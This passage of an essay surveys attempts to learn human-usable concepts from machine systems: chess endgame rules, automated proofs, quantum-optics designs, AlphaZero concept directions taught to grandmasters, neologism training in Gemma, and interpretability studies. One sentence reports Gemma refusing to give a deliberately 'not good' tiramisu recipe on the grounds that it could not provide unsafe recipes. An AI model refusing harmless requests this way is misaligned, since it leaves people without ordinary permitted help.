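Shapiro worked with Michie at the University of Edinburgh. He and Timothy Niblett developed a remedy they called structured induction. An expert divides the problem into a few smaller ones and names them. If a programmer cannot easily write a test for one, the expert divides it again. ID3 then learns a small decision tree for each part, starting at the bottom, and each finished tree becomes a single named question in the tree above it. The result resembles a learned library, except that people choose the functions.

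Shapiro's main test was an ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. With White to move, there are 209,718 legal positions, and White wins 129,825 of them. The chess masters he consulted thought nobody could write a complete rule for identifying the positions White wins, because they could not consciously examine most of their own skill. Shapiro wanted a rule that a person could understand and apply in their head.

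At the top level, the solution asks five questions. In words, it is:

```
if White can safely capture the black rook           won
if a black piece controls the pawn's next square     not won
if the white king is in stalemate                    not won
if Black has a good delayed skewer threat            not won
if Black has a simple way to delay the new queen     not won
otherwise                                            won
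```

The first line that applies gives the answer. A skewer attacks a piece that has to move, exposing another piece behind it on the same line of the board. The last two questions have their own trees, and the question about delays leads to further trees for mate threats, checks and double attacks. The solution contains nine small trees in all.

The first version took four person-weeks and was wrong on 1,918 positions. After another six weeks, with more examples from the American master Danny Kopec, it was wrong on 15. The researchers then obtained a complete database of the ending, which revealed the remaining errors. They corrected all 15 in two hours.

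They could do this partly because the program printed a commentary listing each question and its answer. Shapiro says that errors of similar subtlety had previously taken about twenty times as long to correct. Correcting a rule is better evidence of understanding than a favourable opinion of it, because it requires knowing what the rule's parts are supposed to do. But the people who made the repairs had also built the system, and the thesis reports no test with chess players who were new to it. Shapiro turned the rules into a manual and thought it could help teach the ending, but he did not try it on students.

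The commentary also showed that the program could classify a position correctly for the wrong reason. In two positions, White was already checkmated, but the program classified them as not won because of other features and never reached the question about checkmate. A count of errors would miss this problem, which would mislead a reader who relied on the program's explanation.

### What the experts' divisions contributed

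Once the attributes existed, Shapiro could also run ID3 on all of them together, without dividing the problem. He produced 50 trees this way, all completely accurate. They averaged about 96 nodes, whereas Gaines counts 122 in the structured solution, and they took about 15% less computation to run. Shapiro considered this a small sacrifice for a solution people could understand. Selecting only for the smallest tree would have led to one of the unreadable ones.

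The divisions reduced the number of examples ID3 needed from 175 to 61. To measure their value more directly, Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the divisions. The resulting 66 trees classified about 72% of positions correctly on average, not much better than the 62% that always answering "won" would achieve.

Shapiro expressed the difference in bits. The result of a randomly chosen position carries 0.959 bits of information, slightly less than a coin toss because wins are more common. A perfect rule supplies all of it. The trees learned without the divisions supplied 0.151 bits, so he credited the divisions with the other 0.808, or 84%. He acknowledged that some of the gap might come from ID3, which had to handle many more attributes at once without the divisions.

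By this estimate, the experts supplied most of what made the small set of examples useful. This suggests that structured induction would help much less in an unfamiliar domain, where nobody knows how to divide the problem. But Shapiro's own experience suggests otherwise. He knew nothing about this ending at the start, and his team reached 99% accuracy before consulting a specialist. He says he could later discuss its complexities with Kopec as an equal. So people can develop useful divisions while still learning a subject. Shapiro did, however, start with the concepts of chess, including stalemate and double attack, and with books about related endings.

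Readability also suffered when the researchers adjusted the attributes to fit the data. For the ending of king and pawn against king, they had a complete database from the beginning and often changed an attribute just to correct a single failure. Shapiro describes the resulting attributes as cumbersome and "internally opaque". He also noticed that exceptions took up a lot of space. The tree for deciding whether the pawn can run safely to the last row had 17 nodes. Without two attributes for special cases, it had 13 and still classified 99.998% of the positions correctly.

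### When the machine proposes the parts

Muggleton gave the machine a larger role in *Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction*. Duce looks for combinations of conditions that recur in a set of rules and proposes a new concept for them. A person then decides whether to accept the concept and what to call it. When Duce reorganised the rules for the pawn ending, the chess expert Ivan Bratko found its new concepts meaningful. According to Gaines, Duce produced 13 subproblems and took much less time than the original project.

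Duce provides one of the few early cases in which an expert approved of concepts that a machine had proposed. But the test was selective, because a person could reject any proposal that made no sense. Duce also built its concepts from attributes that Shapiro's team had written.

Gaines tried to do without the human divisions. He thought even Shapiro's nine trees were fairly difficult to understand, and blamed the format, because a decision tree often has to repeat the same tests in several branches. Gaines's program, Induct, instead writes a general rule followed by its exceptions, which may have exceptions of their own. In one of Quinlan's rook-and-knight problems, 613 of the 647 cases fall under the rule that the game is safe. The other 34 are exceptions in which the king, knight and rook are in line, the rook bears on the other two pieces, and two conditions about distances hold. The original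 tree spreads this information over many branches.

When Gaines gave Induct the data for the pawn ending without any divisions, it produced a structure about as simple as the one based on the experts' divisions, and the main parts of the two were similar. The two matched less closely on 53 cases that needed a further layer of exceptions. Gaines suggested that there might have been too few of these cases for Induct to find the relevant attributes, and that the human concepts for them were rather artificial. He left the differences for chess experts to examine.

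Gaines's result suggests that a better format can replace some of the human work of dividing up a problem. But Induct still relied on human concepts, because it received all 36 questions that Shapiro's team had devised. Gaines himself, rather than a group of chess players, judged the result comprehensible.

### Two bishops against a knight

John Roycroft, a leading authority on endgames, told Shapiro that the best experts could not explain the harder ending of rook and pawn against rook, or even play it reliably. Roycroft later tried to master another difficult ending, in which White has two bishops and Black has a knight. Experts had long thought that Black could usually draw by reaching a defensive position published in 1851. In 1983, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the result of every position and showed that White can nearly always win, although it may take 66 moves.

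Roycroft could look up the best move in any position, but the database contained no reasons for the moves. It had no equivalent of the "delayed skewer" and did not mark where one part of a plan ended and the next began. Roycroft could describe parts of the process, such as driving Black out of the old defensive position, but he did not find rules that would let a player win reliably. He still could not explain the purpose of long stretches of the play.

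The grandmaster John Nunn used Thompson's databases to find instructive positions, which he explained in terms that players could use at the board. His three books, published between 1992 and 1995, covered more than twenty of the endings Thompson had computed. Nunn was a mathematician as well as one of the world's strongest players, and the work took him years. Unlike Shapiro's rules, his explanations did not have to cover every position.

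### The Robbins conjecture

In a proof, unlike in a database, each step follows from earlier ones for a stated reason, so in that sense the proof explains why its conclusion is true. The proof of the Robbins conjecture shows that such an explanation may not be enough for a person to understand the proof.

In the 1930s, the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether one equation, together with two simple rules about addition, was enough to produce all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The two rules are that the order and the grouping of a sum make no difference. The equation is:

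```
n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x
```

If n means "not" and + means "or", the equation is easy to verify. The left-hand side is true when "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true, which happens exactly when x is true. It was hard to prove the converse, that any system obeying the equation must be a Boolean algebra. Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, worked on the problem without solving it.

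Steve Winker had shown that it would be enough to find two elements, c and d, for which n(c + d) = n(c). In Boolean algebra this is trivial, because c + c = c, so d can equal c. But nobody could assume that law here, since it was one of the laws that needed proof. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, found suitable elements after searching for about eight days. It built them by repeatedly adding and negating a single arbitrary element.

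The proof was short enough for people to check by hand, but the expressions in it were long and had no obvious purpose. In 1998, Bernd Dahn published a revised version in the *Journal of Algebra* that was meant for mathematicians to read. Louis Kauffman, who is best known for his work on knots, published another in 2001. He drew a box around whatever n applied to and wrote the terms of a sum side by side. With brackets in place of the boxes, Robbins's equation becomes:

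```
((x y)(x (y))) = x
```

This has the same content as the original, but the nesting is easier to see, and a reader can recognise the left-hand side as a pattern inside a larger expression. To follow the proof, Kauffman had to invent only a more compact notation for existing concepts, not a new concept.

People can now follow the whole argument. Kauffman's version came about five years after the machine's proof, though individuals made separate efforts during that time rather than working continuously. As far as is known, algebraists have not taken a general idea from the proof and applied it to other problems. Both versions show more clearly that the chosen elements work than how anyone would have thought of them.

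### A proof with almost no landmarks

Stephen Wolfram studied a related case in his 2025 essay *Who Can Understand the Proof?* In 2000, he had found a single equation that is enough, on its own, to produce all of Boolean algebra:

```
((p · q) · r) · (p · ((p · r) · p)) = r
```

Here p · q means "not both p and q". Anyone can confirm the equation by trying the eight combinations of true and false for p, q and r. Showing that it is sufficient, however, requires deriving the other laws from it, which an automated prover did in about a hundred steps.

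Every step of the proof replaces part of an expression with something equal to it. The prover stored intermediate results as lemmas and reused some of them, much as a library-learning system reuses functions. But Wolfram found hardly any lemmas that matched theorems people already knew. One that did is the law that p · q equals q · p. The others are mostly long equations without names. About 25 years after the discovery, he still could not explain the proof in a way people would find illuminating, and he suggested that there might be no shorter explanation.

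His study is one person's attempt to read one proof, and the search program was not designed to look for lemmas that people would find useful. Another proof of the same result might be easier to understand. Still, the case shows the difference between reading a notation and understanding the ideas expressed in it. The equation has one operation and three variables, so readers have almost nothing to learn before they can trace the proof.

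### Entanglement by path identity

In the most successful of these cases, physicists learned a general idea from a machine's design. Mario Krenn was a doctoral student in Anton Zeilinger's group in Vienna, which was trying to create new kinds of entangled states. Entangled particles have linked properties that cannot be captured by describing each particle separately. The group wanted to entangle several photons, each with more than two possible values of some property, but could not work out how to arrange the equipment.

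Krenn wrote a program called Melvin that combined standard components, such as mirrors, beam splitters and crystals, and simulated the result. It found arrangements that worked, and the group published them in 2016. Krenn could identify every component and calculate what would happen to the photons, but some designs used the components in ways he did not at first understand.

One such design overlapped the paths of photons from different crystals, so that nobody could tell which crystal had produced them. Researchers at the University of Rochester had done something similar with two crystals in 1991. Krenn and his colleagues realised the technique could be a general method for creating entanglement, and in 2017 they named it entanglement by path identity.

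A small example shows how it works. Four detectors, a, b, c and d, receive photons from four crystals. Each crystal can emit a pair of photons, one towards each of two detectors:

```
crystal 1:  a and b     both photons have value 0
crystal 2:  c and d     both photons have value 0
crystal 3:  a and c     both photons have value 1
crystal 4:  b and d     both photons have value 1
```

If exactly two pairs appear and the experimenters keep only the cases in which every detector receives one photon, the pairs must have come from either crystals 1 and 2 or crystals 3 and 4. Crystals 1 and 3, for example, would send two photons to a and none to d. Because the paths overlap, it is impossible to tell which two crystals produced the photons. The four photons are therefore in a superposition of all having value 0 and all having value 1, and neither outcome is settled until someone measures them.

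Krenn, Xuemei Gu and Zeilinger then noticed that they could draw such an experiment as a graph, with a point for each detector's path and a line for each crystal. A perfect matching is a set of lines that touches every point exactly once. The example has two perfect matchings, one for each part of the combined state. Physicists could now count the parts of a state by looking at a drawing instead of having to follow the photons through all the equipment.

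The new notation also let physicists work out what the idea behind Melvin's designs can and cannot do. Two more crystals, one for a and d and one for b and c, add a third perfect matching and so a third shared value. The researchers could then ask whether the same method would give three shared values with six photons. A theorem about graphs shows that it cannot, at least without using interference to cancel unwanted combinations. Melvin could only have failed to find such a design, without showing why none exists.

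Krenn had several advantages that Gürol Süel lacked with his two bacterial equations. He could simulate any variation of a design, remove a component to see what it contributed, and rely on a complete theory of how photons behave in such equipment. The mathematics of perfect matchings also existed already, so he only had to recognise the connection. The specialists who had wanted the experiment took the key step from the design to the general method themselves, in about a year.

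The group later built the notation into a new program, Theseus, which Krenn and other colleagues described in 2021. It starts with a graph that contains many possible lines, adjusts their strengths to produce the desired state, and removes lines as long as the design still works. The resulting designs are small, and physicists can look for the principle behind them in a graph rather than a full plan of the equipment. Here a preference for short descriptions helped people understand the results, but only after they had found a good language for the descriptions.

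## New concepts drawn out of neural networks

Krenn could analyze Melvin's designs piece by piece because every piece was a mirror, a crystal or some other component that physicists already knew. What a trained neural network has learned, by contrast, is spread over its weights, so anyone who wants to learn a new concept from it has to find the concept first. The most thorough attempt to find such concepts and teach them to people comes from chess.

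### Searching AlphaZero for directions

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. It chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, guided by a neural network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be calculated accurately from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have.

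They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. To find one, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in a position with one that it rejected. Here is the idea with four activations instead of the thousands in a real layer:

```
activations after the preferred move    (3, 1, 7, 2)
activations after the rejected move     (3, 4, 2, 2)
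weights                                 (0, 0, 1, 0)
```

Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives 7 for the preferred move and 2 for the rejected one. But the weights (0, −1, 0, 0) also score the preferred move higher, at −1 against −4, so one comparison is not enough to determine which direction matters. Schut and colleagues required the same weights to work at every step of the preferred line and against several rejected lines. From the sets of weights that passed, they chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

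This produced many directions, including some for familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. The researchers first kept those that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions exemplifying the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the examples taught it something beyond general chess skill. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

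To select novel concepts, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. In one layer, the activations varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The test measures what is typical of AlphaZero's games, so it could count an idea as new when people already have it but seldom play it.

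### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
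|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but the stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.) Together, the players solved 13 puzzles (25%) before and 24 (46%) after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

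Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and their results do not support a much stronger claim. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for gains and losses of whole puzzles in these proportions, so the average is less certain than they report. The study used random positions as a control for the earlier version of AlphaZero but not for the grandmasters. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, although they think this is less likely with such strong players.

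Nobody could explain the concepts to the grandmasters, because the method yields a direction and a set of positions but no written description. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black can attack it with a pawn, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. The detour, which looks pointless, draws the pawn forward and weakens Black's king, so White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. The sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

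In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans exploit an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, but say it is unclear exactly what they have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

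The chess databases that Roycroft studied listed the best moves without grouping them. A direction at least groups positions that may call for the same plan, which gave the players something to learn from. It is hard to say what they learned. They could sometimes predict AlphaZero's move, and one of them explained the purpose of the queen move in detail, but the study does not report that anyone stated the concept as a rule.

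### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues remark that any description in ordinary language would make a new concept resemble old ones, and that the concept might need a new term. One of them, Been Kim, develops this idea with two other researchers at Google DeepMind in a position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently and should develop new words for each other's concepts.

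They accept that a long enough description in existing words may be possible for any concept, but ask readers to imagine discussing houses without the word "house". A speaker would have to repeat the description every time, and could not easily build on it to form words such as "houseboat". A useful word also has to be specific enough to inform and general enough to reuse, a trade-off similar to the one in the description-length rule. They give the example of a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, which nobody would need twice.

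Hewitt and colleagues also hope that new words would discourage people from seeing familiar ideas in machines. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept a separate name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. McDermott wanted neutral names for the same reason.

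They consider the objection that larger models will end up with human concepts anyway, which partly resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis. They reply that machines with superhuman abilities will have concepts that people lack, so the gap will widen. AlphaZero gives both sides some support, since its network encodes many human chess concepts and apparently others too. They also consider the suggestion that researchers should just map every circuit in a network, and reply that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand how it works.

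But a name only lets people refer to a concept. Hewitt and colleagues say that people still have to learn what the name means, and that they can do so only if the concept is close enough to what they already know.

To show how new words could work, the researchers added some to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. A language model represents every word as a list of numbers. The researchers adjusted the numbers for each new word, and nothing else in the model, until prompts containing the word led to the responses they wanted. One word made answers longer when a prompt asked for a minimum length. Another made answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had found a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. With the new word, its guesses varied much more.

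These words taught human concepts to a machine, and only one experiment tried to draw a concept out of it. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and an "extremely" good answer in this new sense, Gemma gave a recipe. When they asked for an extremely not good answer, it refused, saying that it could not provide unsafe recipes. Readers could learn from this that Gemma gave refusals low scores, but that can be explained without a new word. The effect on the scores was also modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

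Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained words for seven simple properties of an answer, such as being short, flattering or wrong. On average, a new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. They then asked the model to describe each word in English and replaced the word in the prompt with that description. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, although the one for frequent use of the word "like" closed only 32%.

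Some of these descriptions controlled the model but meant little to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant answering in a single sentence. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from an average of about 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median response from Gemini, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They show that an explanation meant for people can pass a test checked by a machine without being intelligible.

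People already had words for all seven properties. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a word for answers that a stronger model would consider more probable, a property closer to a machine's own concept. The new word let them control this property, which a handful of examples in the prompt generally did not. The experiment did not test whether people understood the property they were controlling.

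### Proteins, tumours and a pendulum again

Scientists have looked for new concepts in networks trained on data from their own fields. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the rest of the sequence. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou trained a second network to express the activations of one such model, ESM-2, as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, and up to 143 concepts had a match. At most 46 of ESM-2's individual neurons in a layer had a clear match.

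Other features were active on coherent groups of proteins but matched no annotation in the database. Simon and Zou gave a language model examples of where a feature was active, along with what biologists had recorded about those proteins, and asked it to describe the feature. They then tested the description by using it to predict the feature's activity on other proteins. LILO named its functions in a similar way, and both methods depend on concepts that somebody has already recorded. A missing annotation is weak evidence of a new concept, because some features matched ordinary annotations that the database's curators had not yet added.

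A case from cancer research goes further, because people learned to see what the network had found. In 2021, Ellery Wulczyn and colleagues at Google trained a system to predict the survival of patients with colorectal cancer from microscope slides. They grouped small patches of the slides by visual similarity, as measured by another network, and checked which groups were associated with high predicted risk. The group that stood out showed clusters of poorly differentiated tumour cells, which no longer look much like the tissue they came from, next to fat. After seeing examples, people could recognise this pattern in new patches with 87% to 95.5% accuracy.

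Pathologists later tested the feature without the network. In 2023, Vincenzo L'Imperio and colleagues reported that pathologists had found it in 120 of 258 colon cancers. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients whose tumours had the feature died at about 1.55 times the rate of the others. Two pathologists agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread.

The "tumour adipose feature" is probably the clearest example of a concept that people learned from a neural network. The pathologists learned it from pictures and can now apply it without a computer. But the feature was a new combination in a familiar domain, since they already knew how to recognise fat and poorly differentiated cells. They learned from the network that the two together matter, though not why.

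Hod Lipson later returned to the double pendulum with Boyuan Chen and other colleagues. Eureqa had received the pendulum's angles and speeds, but the new system, published in 2022, received only video. It compressed the images into as few numbers as it could while still predicting what would happen next, and estimated that it needed about 4.7. The researchers considered this close enough to the four that physicists use.

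The variables themselves were harder to interpret. Two of the four roughly followed the angles of the pendulum's arms. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. When they retrained the system, it found four variables again, but different ones.

The variables could change because many pairs of numbers describe the positions of the arms. The angles θ₁ and θ₂ do, but so do θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ − θ₂, and any other pair from which someone could recover the angles. Training a network only to predict the next image does not favor the pair that physicists use. Specialists could not name half of the variables the network produced, even though the system was thoroughly understood. Eureqa's short formula for the energy was readable partly because people had chosen the angles for it. A formula in the network's variables might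 be long, and even a short one would contain unfamiliar quantities.

### A network decoded with Fourier analysis

The most complete readings of neural networks are open to the same doubt as those of DreamCoder's libraries. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network added numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had learned this from examples, and its weights showed no sign of ordinary addition.

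Nanda and colleagues noticed wave-like patterns in the network's activity and analysed them with Fourier transforms. They found that the network placed each number on a circle with 113 evenly spaced positions. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past the top of the circle drops the extra 113 automatically. If x and y are the two angles, the network could combine them using a formula from school trigonometry:

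cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

To choose an answer, the network gave every candidate c a score that depends on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where a and b are the numbers to add and k is a whole number. The cosine is 1, its maximum, when c is correct. For a neighbouring candidate, it is 0.998 when k = 1, which is almost a tie, but −0.65 when k = 41. The network added up the scores for a few values of k, which put the right answer clearly ahead. It failed when the researchers removed the cosine waves for those values, but still worked when they removed the others.

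This interpretation is impressive, and it even explains why the method works. But the network's method was a rediscovery, like DreamCoder's `fold`. Mathematicians had developed Fourier analysis about two centuries earlier, and the people who interpreted the network knew it. Someone who didn't could have seen that the weights rose and fell regularly, but might have got no further.

A related case suggests that the concepts people find in a network depend a good deal on their own background. Researchers trained similar networks to combine rearrangements of five objects, and mathematically trained readers at first found different concepts in much the same weights. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues interpreted the networks with representation theory, a generalisation of Fourier analysis, while Dashiell Stander and colleagues used cosets, a way of dividing a group of rearrangements into equal parts.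 In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues argued that both accounts were incomplete, offered a fuller one, and turned it into a proof that a network would be right at least 95% of the time. The proof worked for 45% of the networks they had trained, while the earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee. So people can rigorously check a description of a network, at least for a very small network doing a task they understand.

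### Programs made of learned parts

Some systems combine the two forms, with programs whose primitives are neural. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one called the Neural Theorizer, or NEO. Given pairs of observations from before and after a change, NEO has to find a program that turns the first into the second. It also learns the operations that these programs use. It has a fixed number of codes without preset meanings, and a neural network that learns what each code does to an observation.

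In the simplest experiment, an object moves around a grid. If it ends up one square to the left and one square lower, NEO could use one code for the whole diagonal move or separate codes for "left" and "down". The separate codes are more useful, because they also help with other moves. NEO chooses the number of steps k that minimises

λᵏ × error

where the error measures how far the program's result is from the real one, and λ controls how strongly NEO prefers short programs. Suppose one step leaves an error of 0.10 and two steps leave 0.09. With λ = 1, NEO chooses two steps. With λ = 1.2, the totals are 0.12 and about 0.13, so it chooses one.

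This preference for brevity can make NEO merge operations that it should keep separate. This happened when the researchers set λ to 1.2 in a version with 36 codes, and NEO's score for recovering the true operations fell from 1.0 to 0.213. Only 16% of its programs for new combinations gave the right result on another starting position.

With a better setting and training on about a third of the possible combinations of up to three moves, NEO found programs for unseen combinations that also worked from other starting positions 93.3% of the time. A comparison system that used one code for each whole change scored 98.3% on combinations from its training and zero on new ones. NEO also found programs of up to eight moves, longer than any in its training, with 84.5% accuracy.

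A person can read a NEO program as a sequence of steps and learn what a code does by applying it to different grids. Most networks are harder to interpret than this, but the code comes with no definition. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning is "not guaranteed to align with human-interpretable concepts". They knew the true operations in their experiments, so they could match the codes to them, and they report no test with other readers.

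*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark from the same group, gives reason for caution. It has eight levels of puzzles with coloured shapes, and a system must reach 80% accuracy to move on. NEO did best of the seven types of system compared, but it got only as far as the second level with one shape and failed the first level with several. In one set of tasks where a single shape should change, it made the right change to the wrong shape about a quarter of the time. A separate system given the true operations in advance cleared all eight levels of one single-shape version. This suggests that much of the difficulty in that version lies in discovering the operations, which a system would also have to do in an unfamiliar domain.

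Baek and colleagues also found that some of NEO's codes did not always do the same thing. A written function such as `map` applies the same rule wherever it appears, so a reader can learn it once. If a code means "left" in most grids and something slightly different in others, the reader may understand every step of a program and still predict the wrong result.

### A definition and a direction compared

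The advantage of a written definition over a direction in a network is clearest when a reader traces which cases each one covers. The calendar definition `(in y 4 6 9 11)` settles every case, including ones nobody has considered. On a direction, months 4, 6, 9 and 11 might score between 0.7 and 0.9, February 0.5 and the others less than 0.2. The reader has to decide where to draw the line, and whether February belongs to the concept or is an error. If y is 13, the definition gives false, while the direction gives a number that the reader can find only by running the network. Two people who disagree about what the definition covers can settle the argument by checking it, but with a direction they can only collect more examples.

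A short definition can be enough for predicting, but examples can also teach people, as the grandmasters and the pathologists showed. In chess, examples seem to have worked better in some cases. Michie's experts could make no sense of a perfectly accurate decision tree, whereas the grandmasters apparently learned something from a few of AlphaZero's continuations. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but they show that an exact definition is not always the best way to teach.

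Wentworth's claim that unlabelled symbols are no easier to interpret than unlabelled neurons is most convincing for *identifying*. A direction has one practical advantage over a function from a library, because it usually comes with examples from the world, such as pictures of tissue, while the function may come with only other functions. But anyone with the original data can run the function on it and collect the cases it picks out. A written abstraction can therefore have both a definition and examples, while a neural concept has only examples unless someone finds a good approximation to it in words or code.

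Neither form explains much. The tumour feature and Süel's equations both made useful predictions without showing why they worked. A definition does make the reasons easier to look for, because it specifies exactly which quantities matter, so a scientist knows what to vary in an experiment and what to leave alone.

These advantages exist only if the concept has a definition short enough to read. Defining the tumour feature from pixel colours would take an enormous formula, and pathologists can describe it in a few words only because they already had concepts for cells and fat. AlphaZero's concepts may have no short definition in terms of pieces and squares either. In such cases, a library-learning system with only basic primitives might fail to find the concept, or might store it as a function too long for anyone to follow. A network can still learn it, and people may be able to pick it up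 from examples.

No known study has given people the same new concept in both forms and compared what they learned. Such a study would be difficult to set up because rewriting a neural concept as a formula usually changes it slightly, so the two groups of readers would not be learning quite the same thing. In the nearest equivalent, Hewitt and colleagues used a model as the reader and compared their trained words with the model's own English descriptions of them. The trained words did somewhat better on average, but the researchers had trained them for that same model, and people had already named the concepts.
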